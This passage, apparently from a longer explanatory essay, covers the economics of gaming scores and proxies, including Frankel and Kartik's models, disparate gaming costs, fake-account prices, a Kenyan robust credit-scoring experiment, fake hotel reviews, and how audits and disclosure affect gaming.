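The effect also depends on who has the lower cost. If B had a k of 1 and A a k of 4, stakes of 16 would widen the gap between them from 10 points to 22. Lower signalling costs similarly help able workers stand out in Spence's model.

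### Muddled information

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik find that higher stakes make a score less informative about agents' natural levels, even though observers know that agents are gaming. In the linear version of their model, m stands for the stakes or the ease of gaming. If natural levels and gaming abilities are uncorrelated and have the same variance, natural levels account for 68% of the variation in scores when m is 1, 50% when m is 2, and 20% when m is 10. Gaming ability accounts for the rest. Observers give each point less weight as m rises, which weakens the incentive to game, but not enough to keep the score as informative as before.

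Raising everyone's gaming ability by the same amount wouldn't change these percentages, but doubling the spread of abilities does as much damage as doubling m.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing agents' actions to more people can leave the original observers worse informed. If landlords started using credit scores, for example, borrowers would have more reason to game them, and banks might learn less from the scores about who will repay.

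### Why a judge should give a gamed score less weight

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* is about how a judge should use a score that agents can game. The judge estimates each agent's natural level by multiplying the score by a weight and adding a constant. In Frankel and Kartik's main example, m is 1, and natural levels and gaming abilities are again uncorrelated with equal variances.

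A judge who looked only at data from before anyone gamed the score would choose a weight of 1. Agents would then start gaming, and the weight that best fit the new data would be 0.5. At that weight they would game less, so the next estimate would be 0.8. If the judge kept updating, the weight would settle at about 0.68, which best fits the data agents produce when that weight is used.

The best weight is lower still, at about 0.59. The table shows why, using average squared errors scaled so that a judge who ignores the score and assumes everyone is average has an error of 1. We assume the judge always corrects for average inflation.

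| Weight on the score | Error because gaming hides natural levels | Error because the weight doesn't fit the data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 makes agents game less, so their scores become more informative. The judge no longer makes the best use of those scores, but the loss from a small reduction is tiny because 0.68 is the weight that best fits the data. A judge who didn't account for gaming at all would do no better than one who ignored the score.

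The judge has to commit to the lower weight in advance. Once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data would justify raising it to 0.74, and agents who expected that increase would game more. Competition makes this commitment hard. A bank that underused credit scores would lose out to rivals, and a small college that gave test scores less weight would barely affect how much students prepare for the test. Frankel and Kartik suggest that college admissions may therefore become less accurate as colleges compete more.

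In this example, committing to a fixed weight reduces the error by only about 9%. The gain can be much larger if the worst agents are the most willing to game, as when a seller who cuts corners on quality also buys fake reviews. The fake reviews make the sellers' ratings more alike. A platform that keeps updating may then put more weight on the small differences that remain, which encourages more fake reviews and can leave the ratings almost useless. In the most extreme case, the best fixed weight would let the platform recover quality almost perfectly.

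When a judge has several measures, the same argument supports relying more on those that are harder to game. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of a consumer who spreads spending over several credit cards. This improves the credit score by lowering the share of available credit in use, but it doesn't make the consumer less likely to default. A long credit history is harder to fake, so Frankel and Kartik suggest giving it relatively more weight.

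### When gaming ability is worth knowing about

A judge may also care about gaming ability. For example, a student who prepares well for a test may also prepare well for university exams. Suppose the judge wants to predict a weighted average of natural level and gaming ability. In the example with an m of 1, the advice reverses if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of that average. The judge should then give the score more weight than the kind of updating that produced the 0.68 would, because stronger incentives reveal more about gaming ability.

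Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, found that higher stakes made a test in Brazil more informative. Similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes exam for judging schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap in scores between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with richer students paying for test preparation. But the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university.

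This doesn't contradict the model, which predicts only that scores will carry less information about natural levels. Preparation may teach students something useful, or the students who prepare well may have other advantages that help them at university. Students may also make little effort on an exam that doesn't affect them, which would make their low-stakes scores a poor measure of their natural level. Even so, the study suggests that a wider gap between rich and poor doesn't necessarily make a test less accurate, since the same change increased inequality and made the scores more useful to universities.

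### Groups with different gaming costs

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study a judge who must use the same threshold for two groups with different gaming costs. They give the example of American college admissions, where richer students can more easily afford test preparation and repeated attempts at the SAT, a standardised test.

Suppose everyone with a true score of at least 60 is qualified, and acceptance is worth 1. Gaming costs 0.05 per point for the advantaged group and 0.10 for the disadvantaged group, so members of the first will add at most 20 points to their scores and members of the second at most 10. A threshold of 80 would classify the advantaged group perfectly, and a threshold of 70 would classify the disadvantaged group perfectly. With a single threshold of 75 for both groups, the judge accepts unqualified members of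 the advantaged group with true scores of 55 to 59 and rejects qualified members of the disadvantaged group with true scores of 60 to 64.

Hu and colleagues prove that any sensible threshold makes errors only in these directions. How costs rise determines which group bears the errors. The following results assume that true scores are evenly spread, the groups are the same size, the two kinds of error are equally bad and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. If each extra point of gaming costs more than the last, the judge classifies the advantaged group perfectly and makes all the errors on the disadvantaged group. If each extra point costs less than the last, the judge classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly and makes all the errors on the advantaged group. With constant costs, as in the example, every threshold from 70 to 80 produces the same number of errors.

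Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, construct an example with two equally qualified groups in which the judge classifies the smaller group less accurately, whether its gaming costs are higher or lower than the larger group's. To minimise total errors, the judge chooses a threshold that suits the larger group. If the smaller group has the lower costs, the errors consist of accepting unqualified people, so lower accuracy isn't always bad for a group's members.

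### Can a subsidy hurt the people who receive it?

Hu and colleagues show that trying to remedy the disparity by paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off, because the judge may respond by raising the threshold.

In the paper's main example, true scores run from 0 to 1. Members of the disadvantaged group are qualified if they score at least 0.3, and members of the advantaged group if they score at least 0.4. Without a subsidy, the judge sets the threshold at 0.398, which classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly. If the judge can subsidise gaming, the best policy is to pay about 44% of the disadvantaged group's gaming costs and raise the threshold to 0.546. The judge then misclassifies 2.4% of candidates instead of 6.4%, and this gain outweighs what the subsidy costs the judge.

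The subsidy leaves the disadvantaged group worse off. Qualified members with true scores between 0.3 and 0.348, who were accepted without it, are now rejected. For a member with a score of 0.35, the cost of being accepted rises from 0.47 to 0.99, which is almost everything that acceptance is worth. Members of the advantaged group also lose, because they face the higher threshold without a subsidy.

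The result depends heavily on where the threshold would have been without the subsidy. In the example with constant costs, suppose the judge cares enough about accuracy to pay half the disadvantaged group's costs. Both groups can then add 20 points, and a threshold of 80 removes all errors. The table shows what members of the disadvantaged group pay to be accepted.

| True score | Threshold 70, no subsidy | Threshold 80, no subsidy | Threshold 80, subsidy |
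|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.80 | rejected | 0.90 |
| 65 | 0.50 | rejected | 0.75 |
| 72 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 78 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Everyone in the table ends up worse off if the threshold was 70 before the subsidy, but they all gain if it was already 80. The subsidy does harm when the judge had been keeping the threshold low to suit the disadvantaged group and the subsidy makes that unnecessary.

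Hu and colleagues say that a judge can avoid the problem by offering the subsidy without changing how it classifies people. In their main example, keeping the threshold at 0.398 would reduce the cost for a member with a score of 0.35 from 0.47 to 0.26. But the judge would then accept some unqualified members, and so make more errors.

They also show that both groups and the judge may prefer a world in which nobody can game. In the example with constant costs and a threshold of 80, the judge could lower the threshold to 60 if gaming were impossible. All qualified people would then get in without having to game, and nobody would lose a place.

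### Cheap lying and unusual opinions

Differences in gaming costs also matter when a judge combines many people's reports instead of ranking them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, model people who exaggerate their opinions to influence a consensus. Each person wants the consensus to be close to their own opinion but incurs a cost for misreporting it. The consensus is an average of the reports that gives more weight to people with more influence in the network.

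Suppose a city council asks four residents how many storeys a new building should have and averages their answers. Their true opinions are 4, 6, 8 and 10, which average 7. Lying by a given number of storeys bothers each resident a quarter as much as the council's decision being wrong by that number, and in both cases the discomfort grows with the square of the distance.

In equilibrium, the residents report 1, 5, 9 and 13. Each has doubled their distance from the average, but the average is still 7 because the exaggerations cancel out. A council that took the answers at face value would reach the right decision but would think the residents were twice as divided as they are.

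Now suppose only the resident who wants 10 storeys can lie, perhaps because the others have to give their names. That resident reports 12.4, and the average rises to 7.6. If only the two residents who wanted 6 and 8 storeys could lie, the average would stay at 7.

The general formula uses a measure of how easily each person can move the consensus. If there is only one network, this measure is

K = w²/c,

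where w is the person's influence and c is their cost of lying. The consensus moves by

(sum of K × (opinion − honest consensus)) / (1 + sum of K).

When lying is easy, it therefore distorts the consensus only if the people best able to manipulate it hold opinions that, on balance, differ from the honest consensus. Extreme opinions alone aren't enough. If the residents who wanted 4 and 10 storeys could both lie, their lies would still cancel out.

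Equal costs don't guarantee an honest result either, because some people may have more influence than others. Suppose all four residents can lie at the original cost, but the council gives the resident who wants 10 storeys a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. The honest consensus would be 7.6 storeys, but lying raises it to about 7.96. The resident with the most weight has more reason to lie because their lies move the consensus more than anyone else's.

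These results assume that people know how much influence they have and choose their reports only once. They also depend on the consensus being an average, which lets opposite exaggerations cancel out.

### When equal gaming is harmless

Gaming that inflates every score equally leaves the ranking intact, but it can still do harm if the judge needs more than a ranking. The judge must then be able to predict the inflation and subtract it, as the statistician does in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. Suppose agents A and B both have a k of 1 and the stakes are 8, so a bank subtracts 8 from each score. If a new tool halves k without the bank knowing, gaming adds 16 to each score and the bank overrates both borrowers by 8. It still knows that B is the better risk, but it may lend too much to both.

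Scores must also have room to rise. If the highest possible score is 80 and both agents have a k of 1, they both reach the maximum once the stakes are 20, and the judge can no longer tell them apart. Frankel and Kartik call this "pooling at the top" and show in a simple model that giving the score less weight can help here too. As k approaches zero, the inflation s/k grows without limit, so very easy gaming will push everyone to the top of any scale with a maximum.

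Finally, the gaming itself must do no damage. With a k of 1 and stakes of 16, A and B each spend 128 on gaming and end up in the same order as if neither had spent anything. Frankel and Kartik note that a government that cared about its citizens would count this waste as another reason to give the score less weight. Gaming can also harm others, such as viewers when every film-maker adds an equally misleading thumbnail.

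## Measuring what manipulation costs

The models take the cost of gaming as given, but a platform or lender that wanted to apply them would have to measure it. Researchers have tracked the price of fake accounts, paid people to change how they use their phones, and compared a website where anyone can review a hotel with one where only customers can. These studies measure the cost of gaming or how agents respond to that cost, but none measures its effect on the quality of what agents produce.

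### The price of a fake account

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone number to check that a real person is opening the account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards get round this check by receiving the codes and selling them to people who want fake accounts. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms. They found 17 vendors, and the index uses data from four of the largest at any one time. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) analysed a year of this data.

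Prices vary widely between countries. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules.

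A high price for fake accounts protects a country only if manipulators have to use accounts registered there. Most Facebook users can't tell where an account was registered, so a campaign aimed at people in Japan could use British accounts for about 10 cents each. But on WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see an account's phone number and therefore its country. The table shows average prices across the world.

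| Platform | Average price of a verification |
|---|---|
| Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

These differences partly reflect demand, not only how hard each platform is to deceive. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and vendors recover its cost mainly from the platforms in highest demand. If a SIM card cost $2, a vendor could recover $1.91 by selling one verification each for WhatsApp and Telegram, and the rest by selling one for Instagram. Further sales would be almost pure profit, even at 8 cents. Stricter checks may also contribute. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that messaging apps may vet users more strictly, and that X is "quite lax compared to others".

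### Why a price also reflects demand

The Cambridge researchers examined prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The average price rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link between prices and elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

A higher price can mean that gaming has become harder or that more people want to do it. Suppose that, at a price of p dollars, vendors supply 1,000p WhatsApp verifications and buyers want 2,000 − 1,000p. The price settles at $1, with 1,000 sales. If an election leads buyers to want 300 more at every price, the price rises to $1.15 and sales rise to 1,150. If new ID rules instead add 30 cents to vendors' cost per verification, the price also rises to $1.15, but sales fall to 850.

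The researchers think demand explains the price increase before elections. Anyone who wants to influence voters through WhatsApp or Telegram needs local phone numbers, whereas Facebook accounts can come from anywhere. A general shortage of SIM cards would have raised prices on every platform. But the two messaging apps could also have caused the pattern by tightening their checks before elections. The index tracks how many verifications vendors have in stock, and both heavier buying and slower restocking would reduce that number. Researchers would need sales figures to distinguish the two causes.

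The price of a fake account is part of a buyer's cost of gaming, whatever caused that price. The account must also be worth at least that much to the buyer. If demand caused the price increase before elections, then the stakes rose and people bought more fake accounts despite the higher price.

A change that affects only vendors would be easier to interpret. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the researchers suggest using the index to track its effects. Vendors stopped offering Russian verifications in September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, so the 8-cent average describes the market before that change.

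### What the price leaves out

Failed verifications can raise the price of a fake account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one large provider but more than 90% with another. If buyers get no refund for failures, an 8-cent verification works out at 38 cents per account with the first provider and 9 cents with the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of SIM. Platforms block many virtual numbers, while numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers.

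An account may also be short-lived. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, found in its 2024 report on social media manipulation that X had removed half of the identified fake accounts. If half of a buyer's accounts disappear before they are useful, each useful account costs twice as much.

Buyers can instead pay for engagement directly. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, €10 buys 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment costs 5 cents, 450 times as much as a view, so views are the cheaper way to game a ranking unless one comment raises a post as much as 450 views do.

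The index covers vendors that sell openly. Governments often use their own infrastructure, the University of Cambridge notes, so their costs may be quite different. Prices also don't show whether genuine creators respond to cheap fake engagement by making better or worse content.

### Paying people to change their behaviour

Some gaming has no market price. Digital lenders, for example, turn data on phone use into a credit score, but nobody sells the service of making 20 more calls a week. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured such costs through a field experiment in Kenya, where an estimated 27% of adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. In one case, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

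The researchers built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level, and gave it to 1,557 people. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants according to characteristics the app predicted, such as income or intelligence, which they had already measured in a survey.

Participants received a new challenge each week. In control weeks, they got a fixed payment whatever they did. In other weeks, the app either offered a random reward for one action, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call, or deducted money for it. In the last phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a particular characteristic, such as a high income.

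The method for building a rule that allows for gaming has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's natural behaviour, x, from the control weeks.
2. Estimate how costly each behaviour is to change. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, changing a behaviour by b units costs cb²/2, so a reward of β per unit leads to a change of β/c. Because the rewards are random, the researchers can find c by comparing people who received different rewards. An extra cent per text led participants to send about 24.5 more texts a week, which implies a c of about 0.04. The full procedure gives 0.035.
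3. Estimate how much gaming ability, γ, varies between people. Someone with ability γ changes their behaviour by βγ/c. The researchers estimate γ from how much more or less each person responds than the model would otherwise predict.
4. Choose the rule that will be most accurate after people respond to it.

With one behaviour, the last step means choosing α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β(x + βγ/c))²,

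where y is the payment the researchers would make if they could observe the characteristic directly. An ordinary regression would leave out the term βγ/c and so assume that people won't change their behaviour.

The table shows some of the estimated costs. The last column is the predicted weekly response to a reward of one cent per unit, for someone with a γ of 1.

| Behaviour | Cost (c) | Predicted change |
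|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

Ten extra texts would cost a participant the equivalent of 1.75 cents, while ten extra calls would cost 24 cents. Estimates for individual behaviours are often imprecise. The estimate of 24.5 extra texts, for example, has a standard error of 16.1.

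People also differ considerably in how easily they can game a score. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier to change their behaviour. When the researchers include differences that the survey didn't explain, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming makes a score less informative because of this spread.

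### How allowing for gaming changes the rule

To predict income, the standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule, which allows for gaming, still added 0.542 cents for each call, but it cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents and ignored texts received. It also deducted 0.121 cents for each evening text, sent or received; these are harder to change than texts in general.

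The deduction for texts sent would lead someone with a γ of 1 to send about 11 fewer a week under the standard rule, but only 3 fewer under the robust one. These predicted reductions may be too large, because participants responded less to deductions than to rewards, and the model assumes they respond equally to both.

The researchers also simulated a case in which the most informative of three behaviours was the easiest to change, and half the people could game the rule ten times as easily as the rest. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data, but about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining didn't solve the problem because the rule kept switching between high and low weights on the most easily changed behaviour. The robust rule had an error of 7.3 on the original data and 6.9 after people responded. The researchers chose these conditions to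 show how badly a standard rule can fail, so the size of the gain is not typical.

### How the robust rule performed

In the last phase of the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to the standard or robust rule, and either disclosed the rule or kept it secret. Participants who could see the rule also had a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical gap between the payment a rule produced and the payment the researchers wanted to make, measured as the root mean squared error across all characteristics.

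| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

As the researchers expected, the robust rule was slightly worse when nobody had a reason to game it. Once they disclosed the rule, its error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). When the rule was secret, the difference was only 2% and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.089).

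Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that if a lender switched to the robust rule at the same time as disclosing, its error would be only 9.3% higher than with the secret standard rule. Disclosing the robust rule raised that rule's own error by about 11%.

When participants could see the rule, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when the rule was secret. Most of the individual changes were not statistically significant, but the pattern supports the idea that finding out what a rule rewards is part of the cost of gaming it.

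The model predicted the robust rule's error well but greatly overestimated the standard rule's error. When the rules were public, it predicted an error of $4.02 for the robust rule, compared with an actual error of $4.13, and $7.78 for the standard rule, compared with an actual error of $4.64. A lender could have used these predictions to choose the better rule but not to judge how much it would gain by switching.

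The average improvement may also be larger than a lender should expect. The researchers chose characteristics partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed, and they acknowledge in the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that the characteristics may not be representative. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage after disclosure was 5%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Phone use was a weak proxy for income, explaining only about 3% of the variation. Paying everyone the average amount would have increased the error in control weeks by less than 2%.

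The costs might fall as people learn. To approximate this learning, the researchers held focus groups on the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with participants when they joined, according to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper. But borrowers who spent years trying to get larger loans could still discover easier methods.

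Experiments like this are expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates. Even so, in a simulation for income, a rule based on these answers had an error of $3.64 after disclosure, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the rule based on measured costs. For intelligence, the survey made almost no difference.

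The experiment concerns sorting, not motivation, and the model leaves out behaviour that improves the target, so the results don't show whether people would improve the target instead if gaming were harder.

### Hotel reviews on two websites

Gaming costs can also differ because institutions have different rules. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2012) compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only people who had booked at least one night through the site in the previous six months could post.

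Posting a fake review on Expedia required booking a room and paying by credit card, which also made the reviewer easier to identify. A hotel that booked its own room would get some of the money back, but one that wanted to attack a rival would have to pay that rival. TripAdvisor required neither a booking nor a payment. The researchers note that people on Fiverr, a website for small jobs, offered to write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5.

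Mayzlin and colleagues asked whether the gap between the two sites' reviews was larger for hotels whose owners or neighbours had more reason to post fake ones. A gap alone might only reflect a difference in the tastes of the sites' users, and some hotels might have worse reviews on TripAdvisor because they really are worse.

The following invented figures show how this works for negative reviews, meaning those with one or two stars.

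| Hotel | Negative on TripAdvisor | Negative on Expedia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to an independent hotel | 25% | 16% | 9 points |
| No hotel nearby | 20% | 16% | 4 points |

The four-point gap for the isolated hotel could reflect harsher reviewers on TripAdvisor. The gap for the hotel with a neighbour is five points larger, and the method attributes those extra points to fake reviews by the neighbour. If each hotel has 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, five points amount to six reviews.

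The researchers expected independent hotels with small owners to post the most fake reviews and chain hotels owned by companies with many hotels to post the fewest, because the reputational damage from getting caught could extend well beyond one hotel. A fake review would cost either kind of hotel $5, but the chain hotels would face a larger expected penalty.

The average hotel in the study had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, of which 37 had five stars and 30 had one or two. The researchers estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimate that a hotel next to an independent hotel with a small owner had six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no neighbour within half a kilometre. This second figure combines the effect of having a neighbour with the effect of who owns that neighbour.

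These numbers are large enough to change a ranking. Suppose two equally good neighbouring hotels each average 3.5 stars in their genuine reviews. If one adds seven fake five-star reviews to its 113 genuine ones, its average rises to 3.59. If the other has 114 genuine reviews and receives six fake one-star reviews, its average falls to 3.38.

### What identifies the fake reviews

The study doesn't label any particular review as fake. Its estimates depend on the assumption that TripAdvisor and Expedia users value a hotel's ownership type, and that of its neighbours, in the same way. If TripAdvisor users liked independent hotels more than Expedia users did, those hotels would have extra five-star reviews on TripAdvisor even without gaming.

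The evidence from neighbours is harder to explain this way. A taste for independent hotels wouldn't obviously lead TripAdvisor users to give worse reviews to the hotel next door. There could still be another explanation. For example, independent hotels may operate in different kinds of areas, and the two sites' users may react differently to those areas. The researchers control for many observable hotel characteristics and also use data from Orbitz, a travel site that had both verified and unverified reviews.

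If the assumption holds, the estimates are differences between hotels rather than total amounts of gaming. If a chain hotel posted three fake positive reviews of itself and an independent hotel posted ten, the method would detect only the difference of seven. The study also doesn't put a money value on the risk to a hotel's reputation, so it can't be used to predict how many fake reviews would disappear if the penalty rose by a given amount.

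Mayzlin and colleagues measure reviews but not service, so they can't show whether hotels that can fake reviews more easily spend less on their rooms or staff. It is also unclear in theory whether fake reviews favour worse hotels. In one earlier model they describe, producers of lower-quality goods spend more on fake reviews, which leads consumers to make worse choices. Another has an equilibrium in which the better producer spends more and consumers benefit.

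## Raising or lowering the cost of gaming by design

The designer of a rule generally determines part of the cost of gaming it, by checking claims, publishing the rule or keeping it secret, moving the standard, or testing people more than once. A lender, for example, decides how often to check bank statements, though it doesn't set the price of a forged one.

### Checking claims

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model of audits, the expected cost of a lie is its direct cost plus the chance of detection multiplied by what the liar loses if caught. In their example, a loan applicant is one point short of the lender's threshold. If caught lying, the applicant would lose the loan, worth 1, and pay a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. The applicant can close the gap in four ways.

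| Route | Direct cost | Price at 5% detection | Price at 20% detection | Price at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstate assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Overstate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the chance of detection is 5%, the applicant overstates assets, but when it is 40%, the same applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at 20%, where the expected loss from being caught, 0.4, equals the saving from lying. Two groups with identical costs can therefore behave quite differently if one applies to a lender that checks and the other applies to a college that doesn't.

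The lender has to check every route that costs the applicant less than honesty. If it checked assets 40% of the time but never checked income, the applicant would overstate income at a cost of 0.3. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing what to check is computationally intractable in general when applicants have different sets of routes and the lender has a fixed budget for checks.

In the basic model, the chance of detection depends on which features the applicant lies about, not on the size of the lies. A check therefore adds a fixed expected cost to lying about a feature, which affects behaviour differently from a higher cost per point. With the quadratic costs used earlier, raising the unit cost of gaming from 0.2 to 0.8 increases improvement only from 0.2 to 0.5 points. At the original costs, the applicant's best mix of improvement and gaming costs 0.08, while closing the whole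 gap honestly costs 0.4. Lying therefore saves 0.32, and a 16% chance of losing 2 cancels that saving. At that point, improvement jumps from 0.2 points to the full 1.

Checks don't always lead applicants to improve. If an applicant is two points short and closing the gap honestly would cost more than the loan is worth, they give up once detection reaches 34%.

If larger lies are easier to catch, people may tell a lender several small ones instead. Suppose a one-point lie has a 40% chance of detection, and the chance is proportional to the square of the lie's size. Two half-point lies about different features then have a 10% chance each, and the lender has only a 19% chance of catching at least one.

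### The least checking that deters gaming

Checks also flag some honest applicants by mistake. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and half are qualified. The unqualified applicants can't improve, but they can reach the threshold by lying, at a cost of 0.2. A loan is still worth 1 and getting caught still costs 2. Each ten percentage points of detection causes the lender to wrongly flag another 1% of honest applicants. An unqualified applicant gains 0.8 from a successful lie, so the lender needs a detection rate of 40% to deter lying.

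| Chance of catching a lie | Unqualified applicants accepted | Qualified applicants wrongly flagged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 20% | 400 | 10 | 590 |
| 30% | 350 | 15 | 635 |
| 40% | 0 | 20 | 980 |
| 70% | 0 | 35 | 965 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 950 |

When checking is below 40%, it removes only the liars it catches. At 40%, the remaining liars stop applying, so checking beyond that level only harms honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy is highest at the lowest level of checking that deters gaming, provided that deterrence improves accuracy more than false flags reduce it. Welfare, which also counts the harm to people wrongly accused, peaks at the same level under a similar condition.

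Very heavy checking can drive away the people the lender wants. If the penalty for getting caught were 20 instead of 2, a detection rate of 4% would deter gaming. At detection rates above 50%, honest applicants would expect to lose more from a false accusation than the loan is worth and would stop applying too.

The sharp peak arises because every unqualified applicant faces the same costs. In practice, some people have less to lose. Someone who would lose only 1 if caught would keep lying until the detection rate reached 80%, and a lender might do better to tolerate a few such people than to double its checks on everyone. The best policy may therefore allow some gaming.

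### Better detection or harsher penalties

Applicants respond only to the product of the detection rate and the loss, so a 10% chance of losing 8 deters them as much as a 40% chance of losing 2. But these policies have different effects on honest applicants. The next table compares several policies that are barely strong enough to deter gaming. It assumes that checks reduce the total value by 0.15 at full detection, where 1 is the value of deciding every case correctly, and that the harm to a wrongly accused person is the square of the loss.

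| Loss if caught | Detection rate | Honest applicants flagged | Cost to the lender | Harm to those flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 40% | 20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 20% | 10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 10% | 5 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The lender bears the cost of the checks and of losing good customers. A harsher penalty lowers both because it allows fewer checks, so the lender chooses the harshest penalty the law permits. A social planner, who also counts the harm to people wrongly accused, sets the penalty at a loss of 2 and checks more often. The lender accuses fewer innocent people than the planner would, but penalises each of them much more severely.

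In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's version of this problem, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how much people gain by gaming. If a new tool reduced the direct cost of lying from 0.2 to zero, the planner would raise detection from 40% to 50% and keep the penalty at 2. The model doesn't include appeals or compensation, either of which would reduce the harm from a false accusation and so allow a harsher penalty.

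### Publishing the rule

The model assumes that applicants know how often the lender checks. Publicising the detection rate therefore helps, because an applicant who thinks it is 10% when it is really 20% may lie. Publishing a scoring rule, however, lowers the cost of gaming, because people no longer have to work out what the rule rewards.

Immorlica and colleagues see a case for content platforms publishing how they rank items, because easier gaming raises quality in their model. They don't model secrecy, since creators in their game already know the ranking method, and the claim that publishing it makes gaming easier rests on intuition.

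The argument also requires gaming to cost less than quality while the rule is secret. If secrecy makes gaming cost more than quality, creators don't game at all, and publishing the rule could lower quality by making gaming worthwhile again. The conclusion also depends on creators competing for the top place and on users refusing items with too much gaming.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a decision-maker uses the proxy to sort people. In the Kenyan experiment with phone data, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that disclosure can do this kind of harm. Gaming wastes people's time, and it makes decisions worse or forces the decision-maker to spend more on screening. But they argue that decision-makers exaggerate the danger.

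They use "gaming" only for behaviour that is socially undesirable and wins someone an outcome they don't deserve. It doesn't cover people who use what they know about a rule to become better qualified or to avoid an unjustified rejection. Suppose a bank publishes its lending rule and 100 more people get loans by changing what they submit. If 60 of them will default and 40 are reliable borrowers whom the secret rule had wrongly rejected, publication has caused 60 errors and corrected 40. Counting all 100 as gaming would make disclosure look much worse than it was.

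Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a company or government agency that makes decisions about people acts only partly on the public's behalf. It has interests of its own, and secrecy can hide bias or careless work. They mention a CV-screening tool developed by Amazon that systematically disadvantaged women. They conclude that courts and regulators shouldn't accept a claim about gaming at face value, and that disclosure may be worthwhile even when the claim is true.

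They propose first disclosing information that doesn't help anyone game the rule, such as how often it wrongly accepts or rejects people in different groups. Large differences between groups, or many more errors of one kind than the other, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could try to rebut. Different audiences could also receive different information, so a regulator might learn details that applicants don't.

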